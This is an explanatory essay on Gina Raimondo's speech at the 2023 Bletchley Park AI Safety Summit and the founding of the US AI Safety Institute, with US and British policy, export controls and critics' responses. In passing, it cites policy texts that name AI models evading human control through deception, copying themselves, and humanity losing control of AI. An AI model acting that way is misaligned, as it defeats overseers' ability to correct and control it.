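# Gina Raimondo's Speech at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit (1 November 2023)

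## What led to the speech: US and British AI policy in 2023

On 1 November 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, spoke at the opening session of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. She announced that the United States would create an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of her department. That announcement is why the speech matters in the history of AI policy. Her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), takes only a few minutes to read aloud. In it she refers, with little explanation, to promises AI companies had made to the White House, an executive order President Biden had signed two days earlier, and a British institute Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had promised the week before.

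The summit was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Both governments often used the term "red-teaming" that year, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. A red team might spend weeks trying to get a chatbot to explain how to culture a pathogen, then tell the developer which attempts worked.

### Raimondo's office

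Raimondo spent more than a decade in venture capital, where she co-founded Point Judith Capital, before becoming Rhode Island's treasurer in 2011 and its governor in 2015 (Fortune, 2021). President-elect Biden chose her as commerce secretary in January 2021.

Much of Raimondo's influence over AI came through semiconductors. Her department gives out billions of dollars to bring chip manufacturing to the United States, and it restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Henshall reported in *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future* (2024) that OpenAI's leaders showed her GPT-4 in February 2023, weeks before its public release. She used it to write a speech that she found "alarmingly close" to her own prose. According to Henshall, Biden made her his lead on AI, responsible for controlling access to the chips that the most advanced systems need and for ensuring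 that those systems are safe. Henshall also found that she was popular with the heads of the companies she was supposed to steer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who praised her in the article, was one of her advisers.

That profile dates from 2024, by which time her role had grown. Time's *Gina Raimondo* (2024), a shorter profile, credits Biden's executive order with making her department central to US AI policy. So before the order, her influence probably came more from chip policy and personal contacts than from formal authority over AI models.

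### What NIST can and cannot do

According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), NIST was best known for more than a century for its work in the physical sciences. It develops measurements, test methods and technical standards. It describes itself as "a non-regulatory agency" and cannot license an AI model, fine a company or order a product off the market.

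NIST's main work on AI before the summit was the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to managing the risks of AI for organisations that build or use it. NIST released it about six months before the July commitments, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), an update from EPIC, a Washington privacy group. The framework is voluntary, but Nextgov's *How NIST is helping to guide the government conversation on AI* (2023) reported in July that industry and members of Congress were watching the agency closely because it might be in the best position to offer a blueprint.

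A voluntary standard can also become binding when another body adopts it. Biden's order, for example, directs the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. It then directs the White House to coordinate steps by which other agencies would make all or part of those guidelines mandatory, so regulators would enforce text written by NIST.

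### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet, which survives in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises. The companies would

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
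- share information about risks with one another, with governments and with researchers;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief would need in order to copy it;
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or other means of marking AI-generated content;
- publish what their systems can do, where they fail and which uses are inappropriate;
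- do research on harms to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are concrete enough to check, but others, especially the last, come close to describing what the companies were already doing. The fact sheet does not specify which tests a model must pass, who counts as an independent expert, or what result would stop a release, and it sets no penalty for a company that breaks a commitment. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the commitments "a valuable first step" in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and said they had to lead to binding regulation.

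The administration was already drafting an executive order in July. On 12 September, Raimondo and the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, convened eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability) to make the same promises. That day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

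It is hard to say how much of this was Raimondo's doing. The Department of Commerce's press release on the executive order says that she "helped to secure" the July commitments and joined Biden to announce them. Time says the administration secured them "under her leadership". Neither source describes the negotiations, but the department's more modest wording is safer, since a press office has little reason to understate its own secretary's part. The release also credits her with a leading role in a set of AI principles and a code of conduct that the G7 countries announced on 30 October, and mentions an article on AI that she wrote with Secretary of State Antony Blinken for the Financial Times in July.

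### Britain's taskforce and the purpose of the summit

The White House consulted twenty governments, including Britain's, about the commitments, which it presented as a complement to the summit Britain was planning. Britain had taken a different approach, putting £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up to examine advanced models and led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth.

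Sunak explained Britain's approach at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that the only people then testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. They did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and competition pushed them to move fast, so governments should not leave them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly judge risks to national security. But he also said, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. He wanted government to learn to evaluate the models first, and promised "the world's first AI Safety Institute" to do this.

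The institute would test new types of AI for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Sunak's list included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and, as the least likely case, humanity losing control of AI, though he told listeners this was nothing to lose sleep over. In its press release of 2 November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government said the new body put the taskforce "on a permanent footing". Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the institute was to test models before and after release, according to Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute*.

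Sunak's argument had a weak point, because without a law requiring access, a government can test models only if their developers agree. His answer was that the companies had already given Britain "privileged access to their models", which he called unique in the world. But that access was voluntary, and the companies could withdraw it. He offered to make the institute's work available to other countries, in keeping with British hopes that it might serve as a shared testing centre.

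He set modest aims for the summit. Governments did not yet agree on what the risks of AI were, and he wanted them to sign a first international statement on those risks. He would also propose a global panel of experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of AI science. He proposed no treaty or common rules. He defended inviting China by arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power.

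### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed his order four days after Sunak's speech. It appeared in the official gazette on 1 November, the day Raimondo spoke, and the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages and gives work to most of the cabinet. (President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.) The Commerce Department received a large share:

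| Due after signing | Task | Responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days (January 2024) | Require reports from developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 90 days | Propose rules under which US cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Secretary of Commerce |
| 180 days (April 2024) | Start work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | NIST |
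| 240 days (June 2024) | Report on ways to label, trace and detect AI-generated content | Secretary of Commerce |
| 270 days (July 2024) | Issue guidelines on safe development and on red-teaming; help make test environments available | NIST |
| 270 days | Report on models whose weights anyone can download | National Telecommunications and Information Administration |
| 270 days | Plan for promoting AI standards abroad | Secretary of Commerce |

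Section 4.1 of the order contains NIST's main assignment. Within 270 days, NIST had to write a companion to its risk framework for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and another to its existing guidance on secure software. It had to start an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, with attention to those that could cause harm in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to write guidelines for developers to red-team their own models, and to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation on testbeds, which are facilities equipped for rigorous and repeatable testing. The order does not tell NIST to examine any company's model itself. The closest task to that went to the Department of Energy, which had to build tools for evaluating whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

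Under section 4.2 of the order, the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" companies to report. The legal basis for this requirement is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. The requirement covers "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to block those uses.

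Nobody can check whether a model meets a definition like that before the model exists, and the order also required reports on planned training. So it set an interim threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer knows in advance. The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetical steps), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of a computing cluster had to report it if its machines were in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster needs a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary could change these numbers.

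A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it guarded them against theft, and how the model did in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. The testing requirement linked the two halves of the order by making guidance from an agency without regulatory powers the standard for a compulsory report. Reports were due to begin after 90 days, but the guidance was not due until after 270. Until then, the order asked for the results of any relevant tests a company had chosen to run, for instance on biological weapons or on a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 obliged companies only to disclose. This went further than the July promises, but it did not let the department hold back a model whose results looked bad.

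The order does not mention an AI safety institute. The closest match by name is the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board at the Department of Homeland Security, an advisory committee on critical infrastructure. Raimondo was accurate when she told the summit that the new institute would "fulfill priorities of the Executive Order", since the standards and test environments she listed come from section 4.1. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) likewise reported that the order had stipulated the new tasks. The administration decided separately to house those tasks in a body called an institute, which Raimondo announced six days after Sunak had promised one. Congress had not legislated for the institute, and the order provided no money, since section 13 makes everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations".

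## What Raimondo said at Bletchley Park

Raimondo spoke in the opening plenary session on the morning of 1 November. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, opened the session by welcoming the Bletchley Declaration. This non-binding statement on AI risk had already been agreed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. The other speakers included Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Věra Jourová of the European Commission, and ministers from India, the United Arab Emirates and Nigeria, according to TRPlane's *Politicians pledge to collaborate to address AI safety*, a machine-translated copy of a TechCrunch report. Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's taskforce, told the session that people's lack of understanding of AI was "quite striking", Data Center Dynamics reported.

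The Commerce Department published the text of Raimondo's speech "as prepared for delivery", but reporters quoted several lines that do not appear in it. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) links to a YouTube recording of the plenary, which is the best check on both the text and the quotations.

### The prepared text

Raimondo begins with Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. She notes that three-quarters of them were women and that their part in advancing science has had too little credit. She then names two dangers of the most advanced AI. One is misuse, such as using a model to plan a cyberattack. The other is that "these systems may not operate as we intend", which could cover anything from a model that follows instructions incorrectly to one that humans can no longer control.

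The British hosts had divided the subject differently. *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit* lists four themes for the morning's discussions: global safety and security, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. Raimondo's text has little on the last theme and does not mention discrimination or lost jobs, which some critics wanted the summit to examine more closely.

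Raimondo builds her case for the institute on what the administration had already done. US companies had promised to test their models, reduce harmful capabilities and guard against theft, and Biden's order added a duty to report test results. But these promises and reports are of little use until someone has worked out what a good test is. Raimondo turns next to "standards and testing capability", which she calls critical for safety, and announces the institute.

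Raimondo says the order directs her department "to ask frontier AI developers to disclose" their red-teaming, safety and cybersecurity measures, but the order's own wording, in the Federal Register, is "shall require". A company can turn down a request, so the two verbs describe different policies. Her next sentence refers to "reporting requirements", so she was probably not denying that the duty was compulsory, and the softer verb may be diplomacy or loose drafting. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* nonetheless described the order as requiring developers to share the results of safety tests. Raimondo also leaves out the duties to report who holds a model's weights and where large computing clusters are.

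Jourová recommended a similar mixture to the same audience, "smart regulations combined with voluntary commitments". But the European Union was writing a law on AI at the time, while the compulsory part of the American mixture was a duty to disclose information.

### What the institute was to do

In Raimondo's text, the institute's two main tasks are to "facilitate the development of standards for safety, security, and testing" and to provide environments for evaluating known and emerging risks from frontier AI. According to an attendee's account in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, the announcement caused a little surprise in the room, coming so soon after Britain's own.

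The administration described the institute in three other documents that week, and the descriptions differ slightly. On the day of the speech, the U.S. Department of Commerce issued a press release, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), and a White House fact sheet from Vice President Kamala Harris's office, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), gave a longer list. NIST (2023) published its own release on 2 November.

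| Document | Testing | Standards and guidance | Foreign partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raimondo's prepared text | Provide environments for evaluating known and emerging risks | Standards for safety, security and testing | Formal partnership with Britain; wider cooperation "across the globe" |
| Commerce press release | Lead the government's work on evaluating the most advanced models; provide test environments for researchers | The same, plus standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Similar institutes in "ally and partner nations", including Britain's |
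| White House fact sheet | Conduct evaluations, including red-teaming | Guidelines and benchmarks; technical guidance for regulators | Peer institutions abroad, including Britain's |
| NIST release | Work with other agencies on evaluations and testbeds | Support for NIST's voluntary risk framework | Organisations in "ally and partner countries" |

The most important difference is who does the testing. A body that provides test environments supplies the equipment and methods but may leave the testing to others. The White House wanted the institute to run evaluations itself, as Britain's was going to. Raimondo's text fits either arrangement.

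The White House also tied the institute more closely to regulation. The institute's guidance would help regulators considering rules or enforcement on watermarks, discrimination by algorithms, transparency and privacy.

Authentication means establishing where a picture, recording or text came from, for example with a digital signature or a hidden watermark. The order had already assigned the department work on this. Raimondo may have left it out because her audience had come to discuss frontier AI, and faking images does not require a frontier model.

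The last column of the table is relevant to Raimondo's call for worldwide coordination. In her text, she hopes to expand information-sharing, research collaboration "and ultimately policy alignment across the globe". According to the press release, the institute would work with allies and partners, which in practice left out China. These aims are compatible, since a government can work closely with its allies and more loosely with other countries. But of the foreign relationships Raimondo mentioned, only the one with Britain came with a specific commitment, a formal partnership, and she did not say what it would contain.

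### Money, law and access to models

Neither the speech nor the press release gives the institute's budget or staff size. They also cite no law establishing the institute and no power to make developers hand over models for testing. The only test results the order required companies to report were their own.

The consortium was a voluntary way round part of this problem. In her text, Raimondo says only that it will bring in partners from universities, industry and non-profits. The details are in NIST's official gazette notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). Any organisation with something to contribute could apply, and NIST would choose among complete applications first come, first served. Members had to sign a cooperative research agreement, a contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. They could contribute expertise, data, facilities or models, and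 work would start no earlier than 4 December.

NIST listed nine areas of work for the consortium. Several repeat the order's assignments almost word for word, including benchmarks for harmful capabilities, guidance on red-teaming, and test environments. Others are broader, such as research on how people make sense of AI. Developers could therefore help write the methods for judging their own models. NIST had reason to invite them, since they had the models and much of the expertise, and it promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". But a company could join without letting others examine its best model.

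The institute's legal position was weaker than the consortium's. NIST cited existing statutes for the consortium, including one on cooperative research agreements and one on NIST's own work on AI standards, but no statute named the institute. *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, traced the institute to "an agency-level administrative change". *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, from the think tank Brookings, also argued for keeping the institute and described it as existing "on a temporary basis".

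National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024), an opinion article published a year after the speech, went much further. It argued that the institute had no authorisation from Congress "to receive funding or even exist", and that the industry it was meant to oversee had captured it. The legal argument is overstated. The article attributes the institute to Biden's order, which never mentions it, and agencies commonly set up offices to do work that Congress has already given them. The title is also inaccurate, because the institute had no power to regulate. Still, critics and supporters agreed that no statute established the institute. This meant that a later commerce secretary could rename, redirect or close it without a vote in Congress.

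### What reporters heard

Raimondo seems to have put more pressure on companies in the delivered speech than in the prepared text. Sandle and Holton, reporting for Reuters, quoted her telling audience members from universities and industry that she would "almost certainly" call on them to join the consortium. She went on, "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up." In the prepared text, industry is one partner among several, and private firms come up again near the end as a reason AI is hard to govern. In the delivered speech, she asked more of companies and conceded that the government could not do the work without them, but she was still making an appeal, with no penalty for companies that ignored it.

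Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reports her saying that countries must find global solutions to global problems but that "we will compete as nations". The closest wording in the published text is "Even as nations compete vigorously", a brief concession before a call for cooperation. If Bloomberg's reporter heard correctly, she turned that concession into a statement of intent. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), published by the University of Southampton, quotes the milder wording as spoken on stage, but the quotation matches the published text exactly and may have been taken from it.

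According to TRPlane's translated version of a TechCrunch report, Raimondo called for the safety institutes to work towards common policy around the world. In the text of the speech, policy alignment is a distant aim that comes after shared information and research, and she does not assign it to the institutes. The translation is too unreliable to establish her exact words, but Reuters also quoted her as saying "We have to get to work together", so she probably did improvise around this point.

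### The nuclear analogy

Near the end of the speech, Raimondo compares AI with nuclear weapons. In the nuclear age, she says, "superpowers came together to cooperate and formulate global mechanisms of assurance". She calls AI "an even more complex problem" because it involves all nations and the private sector, and says it will therefore require global coordination on safety.

The comparison does support one part of her argument, that rivals can cooperate against a common danger without becoming friends. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made the same point to Henshall and Gordon. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though they were hardly on good terms. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security was more doubtful. He said American diplomats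 often complain that China puts its wider contest with the United States ahead of shared concerns such as climate change and space debris.

Raimondo gave the history a single sentence and left out the failures. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and many of the lessons are cautionary. After the war, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It would have given an international organisation control of fissionable raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the 1968 treaty, which came 23 years after the first bomb test, became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable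 to the other and both gained from keeping the weapons out of other hands. On this account, appealing to the superpowers' common interest had not been enough, and agreement depended on a rough balance between them.

Raimondo was right that private firms make AI harder to govern. Governments ran the early bomb programmes, whereas the frontier models were being built by companies, several of which had people at the summit. Her other reason is less convincing, because nuclear war threatened all nations too. Hatz reports further differences that Raimondo did not mention: AI has uses across the whole economy, experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and it is digital and hard to detect. The difficulty of detection matters most for "mechanisms of assurance", a phrase Raimondo leaves undefined. If the phrase means that each side can check what the other is doing, as nuclear inspectors check stocks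 of material, someone has to find a way to check software that a thief or a government can copy.

Even cooperation limited to safety requires trust. Hatz discusses Jeffrey Ding's study of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work in which each side risked exposing secrets. Jointly testing frontier models could carry the same risk, which helps explain why Raimondo could promise Britain a formal partnership but everyone else only general coordination.

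Hatz thinks the analogy is still useful despite such differences, because it can warn against policies that will fail and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Raimondo's use of it works best in the second way, as a reminder that rival powers have made large agreements before. Donelan chose a different precedent that morning, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and said that governments had used it to change the behaviour of private actors. That precedent fits the part of the problem where Raimondo found the nuclear case too simple.

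### The chip controls of October 2023

Raimondo ended by asking every country to help ensure that dangerous AI technologies "do not fall into the wrong hands". About two weeks earlier, while discussing her department's tightening of export controls on China, she had told reporters that AI could do great harm "in the wrong hands and in the wrong militaries", according to Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023).

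The department had first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The new rules, which it set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), closed loopholes in the old ones:

- The department stopped using the speed of a chip's connections to other chips as a test. It now restricted any chip above either the existing performance threshold or a new one for performance density, roughly the computing power in a given area of chip.
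- Exporters had to notify the government before selling certain chips just below the threshold, and officials had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.
- Companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo needed a licence wherever they operated, which stopped them from buying through foreign subsidiaries.
- Controls on chip-making equipment covered more machines and 21 more countries.

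The chip rule took effect on 16 November, fifteen days after the speech. Raimondo said the aim was to limit China's access to chips "that could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence". In the official release, she stressed military uses. She denied any wish to harm China's economic growth and said the "vast majority of semiconductors will remain unrestricted".

The controls and the speech were arguably consistent. Nuclear policy also combined talks between rivals with denial of materials, and several works in Hatz's review compare advanced chips to fissile material, as a physical input that governments can control. But in 1968 the two superpowers agreed to keep weapons from third parties, whereas in 2023 the United States was denying chips to the other leading AI power while asking it to cooperate on safety. That is closer to the Baruch Plan, and Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from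 it that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

### Wu Zhaohui's speech

Wu also offered cooperation, on somewhat different terms. He said China was willing to increase "dialogue and communication in AI safety" and contribute to an international mechanism with worldwide participation, according to an official translation that Coulter, Sandle and James quoted for Reuters. He said all countries, large or small, had "equal rights to develop and use AI", and called for countries to share knowledge and make AI technologies publicly available "on open source terms".

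PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reported that he described AI technology as "uncertain, unexplainable" and lacking transparency, which is close to Raimondo's worry about systems that do not operate as people intend. He wanted a "people-centred approach" that would benefit everyone while ensuring social security, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Gale and Xing (2023) reported in the state-run China Daily's *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* that he also wanted stronger risk management and more say for the Global South. The Chinese delegation asked countries to give development and security equal importance, according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* from the state news agency Xinhua.

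Much of this came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in Beijing on 18 October, the day after the new chip rules. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's text contains Wu's lines on equal rights and open-source terms almost word for word. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Reporters at Bletchley quoted nothing so direct from Wu, though Drexel thought his remark about every nation's right to AI alluded to the chip controls. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* likewise interprets the initiative as partly a defence of China's access to AI.

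The two governments also differed over openness. Raimondo praised American companies for promising to protect their models "from unauthorized release", and some Western officials and researchers feared that freely available models would make misuse easier. Wu defended open release, which Drexel thought benefited China. A common safety policy would have had to settle whether the most capable models should be available to everyone, but neither speaker proposed how. Wu did stay for the government leaders' closed meetings on the second day, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, although nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time.

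## How the announcement was received in November 2023

Raimondo's announcement came six days after Sunak's and set off an argument in Britain about its timing. Sunak's government wanted its own institute to be a "global hub" for AI safety. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "cut across the summit". He called the timing "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead. Other critics objected to the summit's focus on frontier AI or doubted that voluntary testing could protect the public.

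### Did the United States upstage Britain?

Considerable evidence supported Menon's view. Biden signed his executive order two days before the summit opened, and Vice President Harris gave a speech on AI in London on the first afternoon. Bloomberg reported that she spoke away from the conference to get more press attention and that her team was pleased with the result. A White House official told journalists that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and present American policy as a model for the world (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*).

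Raimondo's line "we will compete as nations" fits this attitude. *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network* (Hemmadi, 2023) also quoted her saying it on stage, so Bloomberg's reporter probably heard her correctly.

ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* accused the United States of using the summit to "flog its own domestic AI agenda". The article made a similar complaint about Britain, whose ministers promoted new government-funded supercomputers halfway through the event. Nover's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* argued that Biden's order had taken attention away from Sunak because it gave people more to study than the summit did.

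Both governments denied any tension. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had shared its plans for an institute months before and had timed the announcement for the summit. An American official said the two sides had worked very closely on it. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development" and said close cooperation with it was what he had wanted from the summit. Harris praised his "great leadership" in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters* (2023). Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, noted the complaints in the British press but could not see how anyone had lost, since the two institutes would work together.

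The officials were anonymous and had good reason to play down a quarrel, but their account is plausible. It is also compatible with the surprise that one attendee noticed in the room, because ministers could have known about the announcement in advance even if their guests did not. If the account is true, Sunak promised the world's first institute knowing that a second would follow within days.

Britain was also in a weak position to claim the lead. Sunak had sought Biden's backing for the summit during a visit to Washington in June. Bloomberg put investment in Britain's AI industry in 2022 at $4.4 billion, less than a tenth of the American figure. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill (2023) judged the summit a success, with announcements near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. But he thought other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's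 hopes of global leadership, and doubted they would do so again.

A British official told Sifted (*The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes*, 2023) that they would spend the summit's second day trying to persuade other governments to set up institutes too. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, liked the idea of a network. His Dutch counterpart, Alexandra van Huffelen, preferred to pool safety research in a single body, closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired one of the summit's discussions, thought every country should have an institute but that separate institutes were "not enough" without a network to connect them.

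The United States probably upstaged Britain in the press, but it is less clear that Britain lost anything in policy. Most of the leading developers were American, and the US government was unlikely to leave the testing of their models to a foreign government.

### Harris and the "full spectrum" of risks

Harris spoke at the US embassy for about 15 minutes, to around 250 guests. She also announced the institute, hours after Raimondo, and some reports gave Harris the credit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence and demanded global action. She then described people whom AI was already harming: an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young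 father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not "existential" for them, and argued that safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

Raimondo had spoken about frontier models that morning, but none of Harris's examples requires one. The two speeches are compatible but suggest different jobs for the institute. Harris said it would create standards for testing "the safety of AI models for public use", which covers far more than frontier AI. A new institute would have had trouble doing all of that while also testing whether models could help with biological weapons.

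Harris was also tougher on the companies than Raimondo, who had presented their voluntary commitments as an achievement to build on. Harris called the commitments an "initial step" and a minimum. She warned that without strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracies, and she asked Congress for legislation.

Much of her argument matched what campaigners had been telling Sunak. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the American and British trade union federations, sent him an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) includes extracts. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the people most affected by AI and was too concerned with "remote" existential risks. They wanted it to deal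 with workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode, and police forces using discredited methods of predicting crime. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules.

Some investors and researchers disliked the frontier focus because they feared it would lead to too much regulation of the models, unlike the campaigners, who worried that companies would be regulated too little. Nathan Benaich, founder of the investment firm Air Street Capital, told Sifted that alarm about extreme risks could end open-source development and let a few large companies control the future. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar prediction, according to Hemmadi.

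The case for focusing on frontier AI rested on how fast it was changing. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that the computing power used to train AI systems had grown 55 million-fold in a decade. He expected the next models to use perhaps ten times as much as GPT-4, possibly within a year. A private-sector delegate thought systems that humans would struggle to control might appear between 2025 and 2030. Governments already had imperfect laws and regulators for unfair dismissal and discrimination, but almost no way to check whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

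Few delegates thought only one kind of risk mattered. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants considered work on frontier risks "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. That is true, but it doesn't settle how to divide staff, money or a minister's time between the two. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection, defended the focus on big companies as "a good first step" but conceded to Hemmadi that near-term risks were probably getting less attention.

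The critics had some effect, or at least found more in the final documents than they expected. The Bletchley Declaration mentions fairness, privacy and bias as well as catastrophe. Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London who had criticised the emphasis on existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the declaration's range, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. Britain's institute also made harm to society one of its four testing priorities, alongside dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and loss of control.

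### Was testing enough?

Neither institute could make rules. Twelve civil-society organisations and individual experts who had attended the summit responded on 1 November with a joint statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They argued that a decade of evidence on AI's harms already justified compulsory testing and transparency, and that "enforceable regulatory mandates" worked better than voluntary measures. They compared AI with medicines, cars and aircraft, where they said safety rules had helped innovation.

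The signatories also set conditions for any new institute. It should study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, it should be independent of industry, and regulators and researchers should decide what access evaluators get. The American plan did not meet the last two conditions, since companies in the consortium would help develop the tests and could still refuse access to their models.

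Amba Kak, who directed the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, made the argument to government leaders and company executives on the second day. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she welcomed the move towards independent testing before release but called the companies' agreement "fragile" until legislators wrote it into law. She asked why a developer would change a product in a way that hurt its profits. She said that testing had to have consequences and that companies should not release a system widely until they had shown that they had dealt with the risks. She also quoted examples that Vice President Harris had given the day before, using them to criticise the approach of Harris's own government.

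Some American critics had different worries. Phil Siegel, who runs a non-profit that trains people to prepare for disasters, told Fox News that the institute might be "necessary" but not "sufficient", because most of the danger lay in how people used AI. He said checking only the algorithm was like approving an airline's safety plan without looking at its maintenance or pilots. He suggested making AI companies vet their users, as banks vet customers to prevent money laundering. Christopher Alexander of Pioneer Development Group feared that politics could bias the "safety approval process" and saw no transparent way to appeal. The institute would not approve anything, so there would be no decisions to appeal, but his worry about politics was more reasonable given the institute's weak legal footing.

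At the end of the summit, Sunak answered such criticism by repeating his October argument that governments had to understand the models before they could regulate them. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argues further that nobody outside the companies could verify the results of their tests, and that tests bearing on national security required very sensitive knowledge that only governments had. On this view, a law passed in 2023 would have had to rely on the companies' own account of what their models could do.

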